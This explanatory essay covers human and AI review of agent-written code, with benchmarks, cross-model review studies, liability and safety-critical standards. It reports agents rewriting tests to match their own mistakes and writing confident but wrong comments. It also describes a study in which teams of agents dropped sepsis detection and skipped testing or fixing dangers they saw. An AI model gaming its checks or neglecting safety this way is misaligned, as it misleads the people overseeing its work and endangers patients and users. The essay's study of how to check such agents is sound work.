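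Other actions, such as sending an e-mail or deleting the only copy of a file, are final immediately. Good design can make some of them reversible. For example, the shop could hide a closed account for 30 days before deleting its data, or hold large refunds for an hour.

Releasing a security fix slowly carries its own risk, because attackers can compare the patched program with the old one to find the flaw. According to Zero Day Clock figures cited by LeadDev, the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to four hours in 2024. A team that releases a security fix to 1% of users and waits a day leaves the other 99% exposed.

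### Sorting changes by harm and reversibility

If people can't read everything, they should read the code whose faults would do the most harm and be hardest to undo. Osmani recommends sorting changes by risk, whoever wrote them. A change to a setting might get an automatic style check and a glance. A change to payments would get tests, reviews by two different AI reviewers, a security check and a review by someone who owns that system.

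The table applies this idea to the shop and adds reversibility:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm** | Layout of a staff report: read the specification and look at the result | New format for customer notes: read the interfaces and the data change |
| **Serious harm** | Checkout prices behind a switch: read the interfaces and tests, and watch the staged release | Refunds, permissions and account deletion: read all the code |

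An interface specifies what one part of a program accepts from the others, what it returns to them and what it does when something goes wrong. Someone who reads only the interface of `stock_level` can still ask what it returns for an unknown product, and asking would have revealed that it returns zero.

Sorting changes by risk is hard because the risk depends on everything that uses the code, which an agent or a hurried person may not check. `stock_level` is a single line that looks harmless, but `restock` spends money based on the value it returns. Permission boundaries make the sorting more reliable, because a program that can't place orders directly can't spend money by itself. They don't solve the problem, though, since `stock_level` caused damage through another function. People should also read the code and settings that enforce the limits, because a mistake there leaves everything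 else unprotected.

Osmani suggests reading changes to tests before changes to the code, since an agent may rewrite a test to match its own mistake. Osmani would also refuse to review a change until it comes with a statement of its purpose and evidence that a person or an agent has run it.

Ewerlöf's short list of software that nobody needs to read, such as personal tools and proofs of concept, sorts whole products. A bank's software would not be on the list, but sorting by change would give a different answer for the bank's low-risk changes, such as rewording a help page. The two approaches overlap, because Ewerlöf also says that the effort spent on understanding code should depend on how many people a failure would affect, how well the system contains failures and how soon engineers would notice one. A team whose system contains failures well can therefore justify reading less.

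In *The End of Code Review*, the strongest case against human review, Monperrus (2026) argues that people who review agents' code mostly approve it because it looks right and the tests pass, so the review gives false assurance and delays every release. Monperrus would let agents approve most changes but keep a person for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, conclude from their own tests that only narrow, low-consequence changes should skip human review. The two papers differ mainly on the many ordinary features and bug fixes in between, and whether those need human review depends on how good AI reviewers are.

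### How many defects AI reviewers find

Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people later confirmed, and reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was merged. An AI reviewer examined each change in its repository without being told it contained a bug, and ranked its findings by severity.

The best reviewer used Claude Opus 5 and listed the known bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases, at about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, which suggests that AI review could stop many bugs that now reach the shared codebase.

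The researchers also report that people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure follows from the test's design, in which people get full credit for the half they caught and the agent adds 64.2% of the rest. Nobody knows how many bugs in these projects both would miss, because the test contains only bugs that someone eventually found.

On 800 changes from two large private codebases, the reviewers' scores fell by up to 25.5%. In those codebases, only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Agents also did worse on changes that mixed several kinds of file and on large changes, which is a good reason to keep changes small. People were better than agents at spotting maintainability problems but worse at spotting severe bugs.

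Agents missed most bugs because they failed to understand the code, not because they failed to find it. In the runs the researchers examined, agents opened the file with the bug 95.6% of the time but diagnosed it only 56.2% of the time. They spent about three-quarters of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in only 8%. In one case from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both described what the code was supposed to do. An agent that writes a confident but wrong comment, as Pinto's did about its rollback, can therefore mislead the agent that reviews its code.

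Older systems find far fewer defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers based on models such as GPT-5.2, and the best found about a third of the known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged it by whether its comments seemed sensible would greatly overestimate how many defects it catches.

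### False alarms

A reviewer that rejects every program catches every bug, so false alarms matter too. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models judge short Python and Java programs. The models wrongly rejected 3.7% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix. They accepted about 1% of the faulty programs. When they rightly rejected a program, their fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

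An earlier study by Jin and Chen found far more false alarms, with an average rate of 60.7% in the explain-and-fix condition. Part of the difference arose because the benchmark's test code never ran the checks for one large group of programs. Some faulty programs were therefore labeled correct, and rejecting them counted as a false alarm. Even after Farrag removed the mislabeled programs, checking the reviewers' remaining objections revealed defects in another 79 programs.

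A false-alarm rate of 5.9% can still be a nuisance when bugs are rare. If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, the reviewers would raise about 10 correct alarms and 5 false ones. If only 2 are faulty, they would raise 2 correct alarms and nearly 6 false ones, and developers may start to ignore the alarms.

Models did far worse in Cuadron and Gupta's study, where their judgments of finished code were little better than guesses. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models were strict, rejecting 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Farrag's programs were short and came with a clear requirement, whereas Cuadron and Gupta used changes to real projects, and an agent had already submitted each wrong implementation as finished. Their test is closer to code review in practice, where the easy mistakes are removed before the review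 starts.

### Errors that author and reviewer share

Using one model to review another's work should help if the two make different mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

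A second model can also do harm. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original or a corrected version:

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
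| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 13. The reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the code, and a weaker reviewer made good code worse. A team could avoid much of this damage by having the reviewer comment instead of edit, or by rerunning the tests after it edits.

Osmani describes an engineer who ran four commercial AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places they flagged, 93.4% were flagged by just one tool, and none were flagged by all four. Osmani takes this as a reason to use reviewers that work differently. The low overlap could also mean that many of the comments were wrong or trivial, because it doesn't show how many real bugs each tool found.

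If the author and the reviewer work from the same vague request, they can misread it in the same way. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this is why AI review needs a standard from outside the code. It notes, however, that none of the studies it discusses directly measured the errors an AI author and an AI reviewer share when they have no such standard.

### Teams of agents that check less

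Adding more agents can also reduce checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below a limit. It was impossible to do both, so the researchers could see which goal the agents gave up.

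With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to fix dangers they saw. Each coder tended to keep to its own part. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, and in the sepsis task it statistically accounted for most of the gap. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points and the explanation fitted less well.

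Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager first write down what safety required, then make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part. This brought most of the teams close to the single agent's results. The study used only Claude models and tasks with deliberately conflicting goals, so the problem may be smaller in ordinary software teams, but giving one person this authority and writing down the safety requirements take little effort to try.

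### Who answers for unread code

Organisations also need someone to be responsible for the whole system. Osmani says whoever merges a change owns it, because nobody can hold a model responsible or call it in to fix a problem at night. Amazon reportedly introduced a rule requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* proposes that an engineer owns a system by understanding how it behaves, monitoring it and repairing it, whoever wrote the code. This last approach seems more workable for unread code, since a person who only approves changes may have no way of knowing what they approved.

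Legal liability is less clear. Stanford Law School's analysis of StrongDM, whose agents write and test code that nobody reviews, raises the question of who would be liable if an access-control product failed because of an error no person had seen. It could be the company that sold the product, the engineers who designed the process or the provider of the AI model. Product liability, professional licensing and contractual warranties developed for software that somebody had at least looked at.

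According to the analysis, a seller can truthfully tell customers that agents wrote the software and other agents tested it, but buyers and auditors have no accepted way to judge whether that process is good enough. Sellers also still use standard "as is" terms, so the customer bears the risk of a process not described in the contract. Sellers could instead offer warranties based on test results, but the analysis found none that do, partly because insurers have no category for such software.

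It also warns that when unread software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. That is too pessimistic given how often agents can now find the cause. But a correct diagnosis doesn't settle who should have prevented the failure. To settle that, a company needs a record of who approved the specification, which model wrote the code, which tests it passed and who allowed the release. The company can keep this record even if nobody reads the code.

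### Aircraft, cars and medical devices

Safety-critical industries already require much of this record. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has five levels, and level A covers software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), developers at that level must be able to trace every system requirement through more detailed software requirements to the source code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. The paper adds that code without a requirement counts against certification even if it works correctly.

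That rule would catch the problem in `stock_level`, because someone would have to point to a requirement for the zero. If there was none, the developers would have to remove the zero or decide what the function should do. An investigator could later tell whether the zero was deliberate.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, also bases the required work on the risk. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could prevent the harm. Developers must then write safety requirements for the software, verify each unit and the combined system, control changes, and justify their confidence in the tools they use. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI that is part of the vehicle's safety systems, not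 conventional code that an AI wrote.

*ReqToCode* (2026) lists IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, among the standards with the same traceability aims. An agent could draft the links between requirements and code, but if it misreads a requirement, it may also link its code to the wrong one. The paper notes that even its own tool for keeping such links up to date would need formal qualification before developers could use it on safety-critical software.

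Coding agents will probably be hard to qualify because they can give different answers to the same request. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) lists certification, version control and this lack of determinism as the new problems that generative AI brings to embedded software. Formal proof may avoid part of the difficulty, because a checker gives the same result whoever wrote the code. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a verification tool, reports that the aviation and automotive standards increasingly accept formal verification as evidence. But the checker must also be qualified, and experts still have to do considerable work to turn its results into a safety case that an auditor can follow.
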